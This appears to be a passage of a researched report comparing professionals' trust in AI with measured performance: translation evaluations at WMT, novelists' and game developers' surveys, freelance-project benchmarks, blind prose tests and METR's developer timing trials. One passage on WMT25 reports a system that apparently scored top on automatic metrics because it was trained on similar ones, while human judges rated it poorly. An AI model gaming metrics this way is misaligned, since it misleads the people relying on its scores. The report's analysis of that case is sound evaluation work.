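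Doubts about quality are common across the industry. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* puts concern about accuracy at 72% and about quality at 68%. As with lawyers' worries about hallucination, these percentages don't show how many errors people expect.

Translators' pessimism about their work prospects doesn't show that they distrust machine translation. *How Are You Feeling About 2026?* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports that pessimism was the most common answer, at 42%, in a CIOL poll on members' prospects for the year. A translator may be pessimistic because she thinks machine translation is good, or because she thinks clients will accept worse work for less money. In January 2026, CIOL and two other UK language bodies argued that language degrees remain valuable although "an AI tool may translate a presentation flawlessly", as Sadoux quotes them in *Languages,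 AI and the Future of Translation*. They think the value of human linguists lies in interpreting cultural differences and building relationships.

### How to score a translation

Suppose a German medicine leaflet tells patients, "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen ein." A good English translation is "Do not take the tablets before meals." Two systems produce these alternatives:

- A: "Take the tablets before meals."
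- B: "Do not take the tablet's before the eating."

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional marks each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Suppose the formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Translation A has one major accuracy error, the missing "not", and scores −5. Translation B has two minor errors, a stray apostrophe and an unnatural phrase, and scores −2.

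In direct scoring, a judge gives the whole passage a number from 0 to 100. Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two methods by having the judge mark major and minor errors and then choose a number, perhaps 20 for A and 85 for B. Marking the errors first should make the number more consistent, because the judge has just looked at what is wrong.

Automatic metrics are much cheaper. The simplest ones compare a translation's wording with that of a human translation, called the reference. Both A and B contain five of the seven words in the good translation above, but A contains no other words, so a metric that counts shared words would score A higher. Newer metrics use AI models to predict how a human judge would rate a translation, and some don't need a reference. They are better at recognising a correct paraphrase, but developers can train a system specifically to score well on them.

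### The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition between translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports on 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that the organisers added. People judged the most promising systems in 16 language pairs. The texts included news, social media threads, fiction and transcripts of YouTube clips. The organisers chose hard examples of news, social media and speech.

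Most of the judges were translators, linguists or experienced bilingual annotators. They used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two. For 15 of the pairs, they also scored a professional agency's translation, which was ranked like any other entry. The table gives average ESA scores out of 100 for some of these pairs.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
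| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The human translation ranked first outright in five of the 15 language pairs: the four at the top of the table and Japanese to Chinese. It tied for first in English to Korean. In the other nine, at least one AI system did better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, did at least as well as the human translation in ten pairs. It is a 2025 model, so current models may well do better.

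Systems with high average scores still make errors. Even the best system in each language often scored below 90 on individual passages, although for most passages at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation. A translator who uses a single system therefore can't assume that it has translated a given passage well. In English to Japanese, judges marked an average of 0.2 major errors per passage, or roughly one every 450 words. That average covers 19 translations, one of them human, and the best systems presumably made fewer major errors. Even so, it is sensible for a translator to read the whole draft before delivering it.

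The automatic metrics were less trustworthy than the best translation systems. They ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in every language pair but one, while human judges placed it first or joint first in only two. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that it scored so well because its developers had trained it with similar metrics. In Egyptian Arabic, it came first on the metrics, but the judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and metrics can easily miss that when they have no information about which variety the client wanted. A translator should therefore give little weight to an advertisement that cites only automatic scores.

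### What "human parity" depends on

A system reaches "human parity" when judges rate its translations as highly as human ones, so the result depends partly on who the judges are. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers assessed translations from German to English. They tended to mark down human translations that departed from the reference and to favour literal machine translations. Such judges could therefore mark down a professional for rephrasing a sentence to make it read well, which is part of a translator's job.

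Professional judges also vary. For English to Chinese, the correlation between different judges' scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For English to Ukrainian, judges spent about 0.3 seconds per word of the original, or 200 words a minute, including the time to read the translation and mark its errors. Hurried judges probably notice clumsy phrases more often than missing clauses, which would favour fluent AI output.

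More careful judging doesn't necessarily put human translators back ahead. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-evaluated eight of the systems from the 2024 conference. The conference's own scores could not separate seven of the eight on this sample, while qualified annotators with enough time drew finer distinctions. The best machine translations still beat the human reference on accuracy, but the order of the systems changed with the scoring method, so the study doesn't identify a single best translator.

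A specialist in machine translation also re-marked 40 of the Serbian documents from 2025. The original judges had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly better than the human translation, but ChatGPT's GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had also beaten the human translation, now seemed about equal to it. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it suggests that careless marking explains only part of the AI systems' lead.

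Judges also need enough context to see what is wrong. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes, at second hand, the translator Daniel Hahn's example of the French line "T'es fatigué, toi?" In the novel Hahn was translating, the characters had spoken formally until then, so the informal "toi" shows that their relationship has changed. "Are you tired?" loses this, but it seems a perfectly good translation to a judge who sees only that line. The 2025 conference gave ESA judges several passages of a document at once, along with any video or image, so its results are more convincing than a comparison of isolated sentences. They still can't show whether a system would keep track of such a relationship over 300 pages.

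Finally, a system can reach parity because the human translation is poor. In Russian, the human version scored 70.5, and two AI judges also gave it the lowest marks of any human translation they assessed. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' work may contain errors and may not get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would.

Human editing may matter a great deal. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the 2026 conference's translations. Machine output that people had edited got the best average rank, while translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. The judge may be biased toward text that started as machine output. But if the ranking is roughly right, AI systems now do better than people translating from scratch, though not yet better than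 people editing machine output.

Future tests may not have a fully human translation for comparison. WMT (2026) told developers of automatic metrics that any reference translations for that year's test would be machine translations edited by people or selected by software. A system that matched such a reference would have matched a person working with a machine, so we could no longer tell how it compares with a person working alone.

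### Literary text

Machine translation scored highest on fiction, which literary translators might expect it to handle worst. In Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on transcribed speech. In Japanese, it scored 98.4 on fiction and 88.9 on news.

These scores are a poor guide to literature in general. For all the pairs that started from English, the fiction was the first two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and the organisers selected the news for difficulty but not the story. Marking errors is also a poor way to judge fiction because, as Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge, a translation with no technical errors can score highly even if it loses the author's voice.

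The translator Victoria Livingstone gives an example of a problem that error marking can miss. She once worked on a Spanish version of a public notice that began, "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies." Her Mexican colleague found the literal "patito de hule" bizarre, because rubber ducks are an icon of childhood in the United States but not in Mexico. Livingstone recalls that they wrote "toys" instead. When she gave the line to ChatGPT in 2025, it translated the phrase literally. That translation is grammatical and faithful to the words, so a judge looking for errors could let it pass.

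Researchers in the Serbian study also tried to measure this quality by having the specialist mark passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. A weaker system, GemTrans, had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical mistakes. The figures cover all kinds of text and come from one reader. They are still some evidence against the view in CIOL's *AI Voices* (2025) that humans remain irreplaceable in matters such as nuance and creativity, since at least some systems translated idiomatically about as often as the human translator.

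Literary translators are probably wrong if they believe that AI fills ordinary prose with mistakes, but the conference results neither support nor refute the belief that it flattens an author's style.

### Medical and legal text

The 2025 ranking is even less informative about medicine and law, because the organisers chose subjects that people without specialist training could judge. A medical translator can't tell from a score on news and fan fiction whether her doubts about AI are justified.

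Separate tests at the conference partly support her. Developers of specialised test sets found that even the best systems had trouble with technical terms in some language pairs, although language models had improved in certain specialist fields. The report on the 2026 conference's terminology competition gives its main finding in its title, "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". The conference programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), also includes a test of legal terms in different varieties of German. The right term for a court or a type of company in Austria may be wrong in Germany, and a system that picks the wrong one will still produce a fluent sentence.

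The linguists in the CIOL poll use AI for terms and not for drafts, although the tests suggest that AI is better at drafting general text than at finding specialist terms. Their choice can still make sense, because a translator can check a suggested term against a glossary or a published document in a minute, while she has to read a whole draft against the original. But a good dictionary already covers most of the easy terms, so the ones she takes to AI are likely to be hard, and its error rate on those may be higher than on terms in general.

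Errors in these fields can also do more harm. In the leaflet example, one missing word reverses the instruction, but a 2,000-word translation without that word could still get an excellent average score. A medical translator therefore has reason to want every text checked, however high a system's average score.

### Languages with little training data

The 2025 results only partly fit the expectation that translation systems, which learn from existing text, do badly in languages with little of it. The organisers considered data scarce for both Icelandic and Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Icelandic shows the largest human lead in the table, at about ten points, but in Bhojpuri Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6.

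All the translations into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, scored poorly. Gemini got 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. This counts as one of the nine pairs in which AI beat the human translator, but it wasn't a success for AI. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. The human score is harder to explain. Either the agency's translation was very bad or the judges, whose scores correlated at only 0.17, were unreliable. In both cases, the test can't show how far AI falls short of a competent Maasai translator.

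Developers can't easily fill the gap with automatic scores, because nobody has established that the usual metrics work for Bhojpuri or Maasai. The organisers instead simply compared the output with the wording of the reference translation. The 2026 competition added more small languages, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Until there are reliable human scores for a language, its translators have good reason to rely on their own trials of a tool rather than its reputation in Spanish or Chinese, though the results may surprise them, as the Bhojpuri case shows.

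### Does editing machine output save time?

Data from the 2025 conference allow a rough check of the CIOL respondent's claim that fixing machine output takes longer than translating from scratch. The organisers recorded how long judges took to find errors, which is one part of an editor's work. For English to Estonian, professional translators averaged 90 seconds on a passage of about 90 words and marked 2.7 minor errors and 1.1 major ones.

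Suppose a translator writes 300 words an hour from scratch, so such a passage takes her 18 minutes. If she can fix each of the 3.8 errors in a minute, editing takes 1.5 + 3.8 = 5.3 minutes. Editing would be slower than translating only if the average fix took more than about 4.3 minutes. Some fixes take that long, such as finding the official name of an obscure agency or rewriting a joke, but most probably don't.

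The estimate leaves out some of an editor's work. Judges only mark errors, and can miss some that an editor would have to find, while an editor also has to make terms consistent and adapt the style to the client. But the error counts include systems much worse than the best one, and a translator who works from scratch also has to revise her own draft. The respondent's claim is therefore probably too pessimistic for general text in a well-supported language, though it could easily be true for a poem or for Maasai.

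Another risk of editing is that a translator who reads the machine's version first may keep a wrong interpretation she would not have reached herself, much as the Greek teachers left about half of the error in a suggested grade uncorrected. The high rank of edited translations in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* suggests that this risk doesn't usually outweigh the benefits, but an automatic judge could make the same mistake as the machine and miss the error.

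### People who cannot check the translation

Most people who use machine translation are not translators, and many use it because they can't read one of the two languages. Someone who doesn't know Japanese and reads a Japanese website in English translation can notice clumsy English, but a fluent mistranslation looks the same to her as a correct sentence. A clerk who sends a letter translated into a language she doesn't know can't even notice clumsiness, and she might not notice if the system wrote Swahili instead of Maasai.

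Surveys of such users therefore provide little evidence of accuracy. *Evaluating multilingual digital resources* measured how 4,217 people in six European countries use machine translation and how satisfied they are with it. Readers who don't know the original language may be satisfied with a translation because it reads smoothly, and they can't tell whether it is accurate. Translators' opinions about accuracy are better informed because they see the errors, but they may also remember a few ridiculous ones for years. Livingstone recalls that Google Translate once turned the asthma programme of HIP, a health insurance plan, into a Spanish programme for "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT translated it correctly in 2025. Translators who still judge AI by mistakes of that kind are relying on evidence about an older tool.

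Someone who can't read the output might have software translate it back into her own language. This can reveal some changes of meaning, and would have exposed the asthma of the hip, but it can't show how a phrase will strike a reader in another country. "Patito de hule", for instance, would come back as "rubber duck", and she would conclude that the Spanish was perfect.

Williams reports that the New York courts' policy on AI for judges and staff treats translation tools as less sensitive than tools for substantive legal work such as drafting. The 2025 results give this some support, since the best systems match professional translators in several major languages, while legal AI still often leaves out something essential. But a judge can look up the cases in an AI-drafted order, while a judge who doesn't read Spanish can't check the translation of a tenant's letter, where a missing "not"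 could matter as much as an invented case in a brief. Courts also deal with people who speak languages for which nobody has good figures on translation quality. Approval under the policy means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

Telling court staff to read translations carefully would not help those who don't know the language. They need either evidence of how well the tool handles that language and that kind of document, or a person who reads both languages. A translator can safely use a less accurate tool because she can correct its mistakes.

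## Can creative workers' views of AI be checked against performance?

Creative workers' judgments of AI are harder to check than those of translators, who can use the original text to prove that a system dropped the word "not". A novelist who finds an AI-written chapter lifeless has no original to compare it with, and another reader may enjoy the chapter. Some creative workers' beliefs about AI can still be tested, because clients accept or reject commissioned work, and readers can choose between passages without knowing who wrote them. In such tests, AI has failed at most complete freelance projects but has written short literary passages that trained writers preferred to those by other trained writers. Much of the opposition in surveys concerns consent, income and authorship, so better results may not reduce it and could increase it.

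### What novelists and game developers object to

Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025. According to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% thought AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely, and 85% expected it to reduce their income. About 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, and 87% were about it writing even short sections.

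At least 48% of the novelists must be extremely negative about AI writing novels and also expect it to replace them, since the shares holding each view, 97% and 51%, add up to 148%. They may not expect the AI novels to be good, because replacement also depends partly on price. The novelist Tracy Chevalier told Cambridge that publishers will be tempted by books that cost less to produce, and that readers may buy them as they buy machine-made jumpers.

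Many of the novelists' complaints are about permission and income, not quality. Some 59% said they knew that companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment, and 39% said AI had already reduced their income. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that novelists and others in publishing also predicted that novels would become less original in content, style and language. They thought genre fiction was most at risk of displacement and literary fiction least.

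The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 people in the games industry. Of these, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, while 7% thought the impact was positive. The negative share was 64% among artists and 63% among designers and writers. Of all respondents, 36% used generative AI at work, and 19% of those users generated assets, such as images for a game. These asset makers were about 7% of everyone surveyed.

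An artist could call AI's impact negative precisely because they think it makes excellent pictures. GDC also asked people what considerations or values guide their decisions about AI. An AI tool analysed the 1,600 or so written answers and classed about 30% as opposed to any use. The main reasons were the source of the training data, energy consumption and the risk to jobs. Quality was not among them, though people asked about their values are likely to give ethical reasons. People also combine complaints about performance with other objections. An artist in Washington state called AI "a bullshit generator", which is a claim about performance, but also called it the product of theft and a waste of energy.

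### What can stand in for reliability?

Suppose a publisher needs a cover for a thriller. There is no single correct cover, but we can ask several questions about one made by an AI tool.

| Measure | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the brief | Would the publisher accept it? | How much help the publisher had to give, and whether anyone admires the result |
| Blind expert judgement | Would designers choose it over a colleague's cover? | What book buyers like |
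| Audience preference | Would book buyers choose it? | Faults that only a designer would notice, and whether buyers would mind that AI made it |
| Variety | Do 100 covers from the tool look alike? | Whether any of them is good |

A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another. An AI-generated cover might attract buyers but bore designers, and the publisher might accept it and then find that a rival's cover looks the same. We therefore have to know which measure an illustrator has in mind before we can check her view that AI art is bad.

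### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI can meet a client's brief. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include animations, logos, architectural drawings, audio production and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to return finished work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and would be accepted by "a reasonable client".

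At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the AI deliverables they analysed, and 36% were incomplete. Some agents returned corrupted files or videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. But the few successes were mostly creative work, including advertisements, logos and sound effects for a retro video game.

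By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1% when the result came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. More generous test conditions probably account for some of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, more professional software, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts.

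Developers have released stronger models since, so the best score today is probably higher. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested newer models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, including graphic design (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available points. The scoring gave credit for partly finished work, so the 65% isn't comparable with 15.8%.

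The Remote Labor Index holds AI to a stricter standard than it holds people. Its human baseline is 100% by design, because AI's work is judged against the freelancer's own version. If a second illustrator attempted the same brief, some clients would prefer the first illustrator's version, but nobody has measured how often. The evaluators also know which version is the reference, so any prejudice against AI could lower its score.

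Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. When nearly all the work fails, though, evaluators agree often even if they disagree about what counts as a success. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

The test is easy in other respects, because it excludes projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, although an illustrator may spend much of her time finding out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

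The result also depends on how carefully the client checks the work. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A client who didn't open the 3D model might have paid. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators' verdicts on older AI models' work. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%.

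Illustrators and composers can't use the overall score to judge their own prospects, because it combines their work with architecture and data analysis. AI could also take a good deal of paid work before it passes this test, which requires work at least as good as the freelancer's. A café owner who would have paid $200 for a logo may accept a slightly worse one for almost nothing.

### Blind comparisons of prose

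Law professors' blind preferences for AI answers couldn't show which answers were correct, but in fiction a reader's preference is much closer to what the writer is trying to achieve. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested the preferences of two kinds of reader. Experts trained in leading US Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions.

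The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. Twenty-eight experts and 516 college-educated general readers saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by AI, without being told which was which. For each pair, they chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. No expert judged her own excerpt.

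| Share of choices that went to AI | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, ordinary chatbots | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, ordinary chatbots | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. When experts chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt for style 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it were 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt were 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives the reported odds ratio of about 8, although experts chose the AI excerpt only about three times as often as the human one. The table's percentages for ordinary chatbots come from reversing this calculation. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' original preference for human writing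 as six- to eightfold, but the experts chose the human excerpts only about two and a half to three times as often as the AI ones.

Experts would have agreed with a novelist who said in early 2025 that the ordinary ChatGPT writes worse than a trained writer, but general readers slightly preferred the chatbot's prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, though the experts' preference for their quality was fairly weak, with a plausible range of about 52% to 63%.

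General readers also agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 when judging the quality of the ordinary chatbots' excerpts, while the experts scored 0.41. The 57% preference for AI is therefore a slight average preference among people with different tastes. A publisher might care about that average, but a novelist who writes for a few thousand devoted readers has less reason to.

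The task favoured the fine-tuned model in some ways. Most novelists try to write in their own style rather than imitate someone like Han Kang, and a program that has processed everything an author published has an advantage at imitation. Excerpts of 450 words are also too short to show whether a writer can sustain a plot. Fine-tuning the model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, but that excludes the work of turning the raw text into a coherent novel. The models are now old, and the study can't show how well current ones would do without fine-tuning.

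The novelists and publishing professionals in Collett's survey thought literary fiction was the least at risk, but the study's fine-tuned model imitated literary authors well. A distinctive prose style seems to offer less protection than they expected, though genre fiction may still be more exposed, since the study didn't compare the two.

### When readers know that AI wrote it

Readers in a blind test may still recognise AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbots' excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Among the chatbots' excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more AI-like. A high density of clichés and similar features explained about 16% of that link. The experts may just have disliked such prose, or some may have guessed that a machine wrote it and judged it more harshly.

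Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only the label on an excerpt, as the experiment with Greek teachers did for suggested grades. The exercises in that experiment had a fair grade to compare against, whereas a lower rating for a story labelled "AI" is harder to call a mistake. A reader of a memoir about grief may care whether anybody grieved, and she loses part of what she wanted if nobody did. The founder of Bluemoose Books, a small UK publisher, told Collett that the covers of its books will carry a stamp declaring the firm free of AI, so that the public can decide. In the GDC survey, a game designer in California admitted to hiding any use of AI "for fear of backlash".

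Readers' blind preferences are therefore a poor guide to sales if books disclose how they were made and readers care, but the better guide if publishers don't disclose it. A novelist's prediction that readers will stay loyal to human writers depends on labels and disclosure as well as on prose.

### Variety across many works

Readers who compare two excerpts can't tell whether one of them resembles a thousand others. Suppose 100 novelists ask the same chatbot for an ending and 60 receive versions of the same twist. Each novel's first readers may enjoy it, and every ending could do well in a blind test, but someone who reads ten of the novels will be bored by the repetition.

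Researchers can measure the diversity of a set of works by scoring how similar each work is to every other, then comparing the scores with those for a set that people produced without AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which relying on generative AI for creative writing made the results less diverse as a group. This finding supports the fear of lost originality in Collett's survey better than any preference test could.

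Fine-tuning might make AI fiction more varied. Thirty models, each trained on a different author, should produce stories that differ more than 30 stories from one chatbot, though each model would stay close to an existing author's work. Writers may also change their own work in response to AI. Some people in the survey expected more experimental fiction as novelists try to prove that they are human, and an afternoon's experiment can't capture that change. Studies of variety also need to measure quality, since pages of random words would score high on variety.

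### Would better results change creative workers' minds?

Creative workers who think AI can produce only rubbish underestimate its short prose and some of its logos and sound effects. Those who think it can't finish most commissions to a professional standard were right as of July 2026, when evaluators published their results. But AI's success rate had risen about sixfold in nine months, so that view could soon be out of date. No one can yet test whether AI will replace half of Britain's novelists, and the answer depends on what readers and publishers will pay for. The 39% who reported lower incomes could compare their financial accounts from before and after ChatGPT's release, but would still have to rule out other causes.

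In GDC's surveys, the share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. If opposition came mainly from poor results, it should have fallen as the tools improved. GDC warns against comparing years because it changed the survey, in part by including more investors, marketters and other business people. But business staff and executives tend to view AI more favourably, so that change by itself should have lowered the negative share.

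GDC suggests that the more professionals know about generative AI, the less they like it, but its survey didn't measure what they know. Executives and business staff use AI more than most and were the most likely to see a positive impact, which is some evidence against GDC's explanation. Layoffs may have contributed to the dislike, because 28% of respondents had lost a job to them in the past two years. Only 6% of people affected by layoffs said their company gave automation or AI as a reason, although companies may prefer not to mention it.

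In the Harvard experiment, the public accepted more automation once they imagined better AI, but this is a weak guide to the views of creative workers, whose own income is at stake. The success of fine-tuning gives novelists a new reason to object, since the developer needs their books to do it. US courts consider the effect on the market for the original when they decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair, and Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as evidence of such an effect. If a novelist learned that a model fine-tuned on her books could imitate her better than a trained writer can, she would have to revise her opinion of the model's prose, but she would also have a stronger case for compensation.

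Permission and payment would probably persuade more creative workers than higher performance scores would. In Collett's survey, 86% of the novelists, agents and publishing staff preferred a system in which AI companies ask before using a work and pay for it. That wouldn't remove every objection. The owner of a Norwegian game studio told GDC that the firm might consider AI one day if it were "ethically sourced" and practical, but that it currently has no use for tools that make its art because the staff enjoy making the game themselves.

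## Does experience bring trust closer to reliability?

Using an AI tool every day corrects professionals' beliefs about its reliability only if it gives them the right evidence, and most get little of it. Software developers provide the best test of whether professionals learn from daily use, because researchers can compare developers' estimates with measured times. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

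### What people need in order to learn

People can learn a tool's reliability from use only if they find out soon whether an output was right and can see the errors. The tool also has to stay the same long enough for past results to apply to the next task.

| | When she finds out | Errors that are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Often months later, when a court or an opponent responds, or never | Missing precedents |
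| Doctor | Within minutes for a visit note, but perhaps only if the patient returns for a diagnosis | Trials left out of a research summary |
| Translator | While editing, if she reads both languages | Wrong specialist terms |
| Illustrator or novelist | When the client or editor replies | Similarity to other people's AI-assisted work |
| Software developer | Often within minutes, when she runs the code | Security holes |

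The AI tools in all of these professions keep changing. *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, so its owner has to relearn it every time. A worker who checks ten drafts a week would need about eight months to check the 352 drafts in Lijo's example, and the vendor may well replace the model before she finishes.

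### Timing developers with and without AI

The research group METR (2026) has run two randomised experiments with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their completion times by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

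Because the trial had so few developers, the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, their final estimate would be 22 points off. Taking part in the trial had moved their estimate only four points in the right direction.

Developers get quicker feedback than most professionals, but that feedback is about whether the code works. They rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they don't see how long it would have taken by hand. A lawyer who says AI saves her five hours a week has the same problem. The trial tested developers' beliefs about time saved, and they may have had a better idea of how often the code was right.

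Their error also concerned only their own work. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites large workplace experiments in which developers using AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers benefited more.

### Why METR's second trial ran into difficulty

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

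METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

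METR thinks its estimates of the time AI saves are probably too low, because developers can leave the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if she leaves out those three, the trial will measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Timing tasks had become harder because developers worked on other things while AI agents ran. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

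The developers' reluctance shows that they valued AI highly, but it is weak evidence that AI saved them time, since the developers in the first trial were confident too. METR believes that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants said so in conversation. Such statements deserve little weight given the first trial, but the new timings also suggest that developers had become faster.

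If the 18% estimate is right, a developer who kept believing in a 20% saving was badly wrong in spring 2025 and nearly right by the end of the year. Her trust would match the tool's performance by luck, because the tool had improved and she had learned nothing.

The second trial provides some evidence that developers know which tasks AI helps with. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates that AI cut the time taken by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is modest, but it suggests that developers' trust depends partly on the task, even if they overestimate how much time AI saves.

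METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants can't select, and data from ordinary work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used data of this kind from the AI company Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output there, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

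### Why did developers' trust fall as the tools improved?

Stack Overflow surveys developers every year. Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and its retrospective, *A look back before we look forward* (2026), show that developers' use of AI grew while their enthusiasm for it declined up to 2025. *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) gives the 2025 figures for trust.

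| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Have a favourable view of them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

The tools improved greatly over this period. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the best models completed almost none of the programming tasks in one benchmark at the start of 2024 and 40% by its end. Such scores can be too high if the solutions were in a model's training data, but METR's timings also suggest the tools improved during 2025.

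Part of the fall in trust comes from a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about trust, almost exactly as many as said they used AI, so Stack Overflow probably asked only users. The 2025 figure seems to include non-users. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. Daily users made up 47% of respondents and weekly users 18%, so daily and weekly users who trusted AI were about 28.4% of all respondents. If only the 79% who used AI had answered, trust would have been at least 28.4 ÷ 79 = 36%, not 33%.

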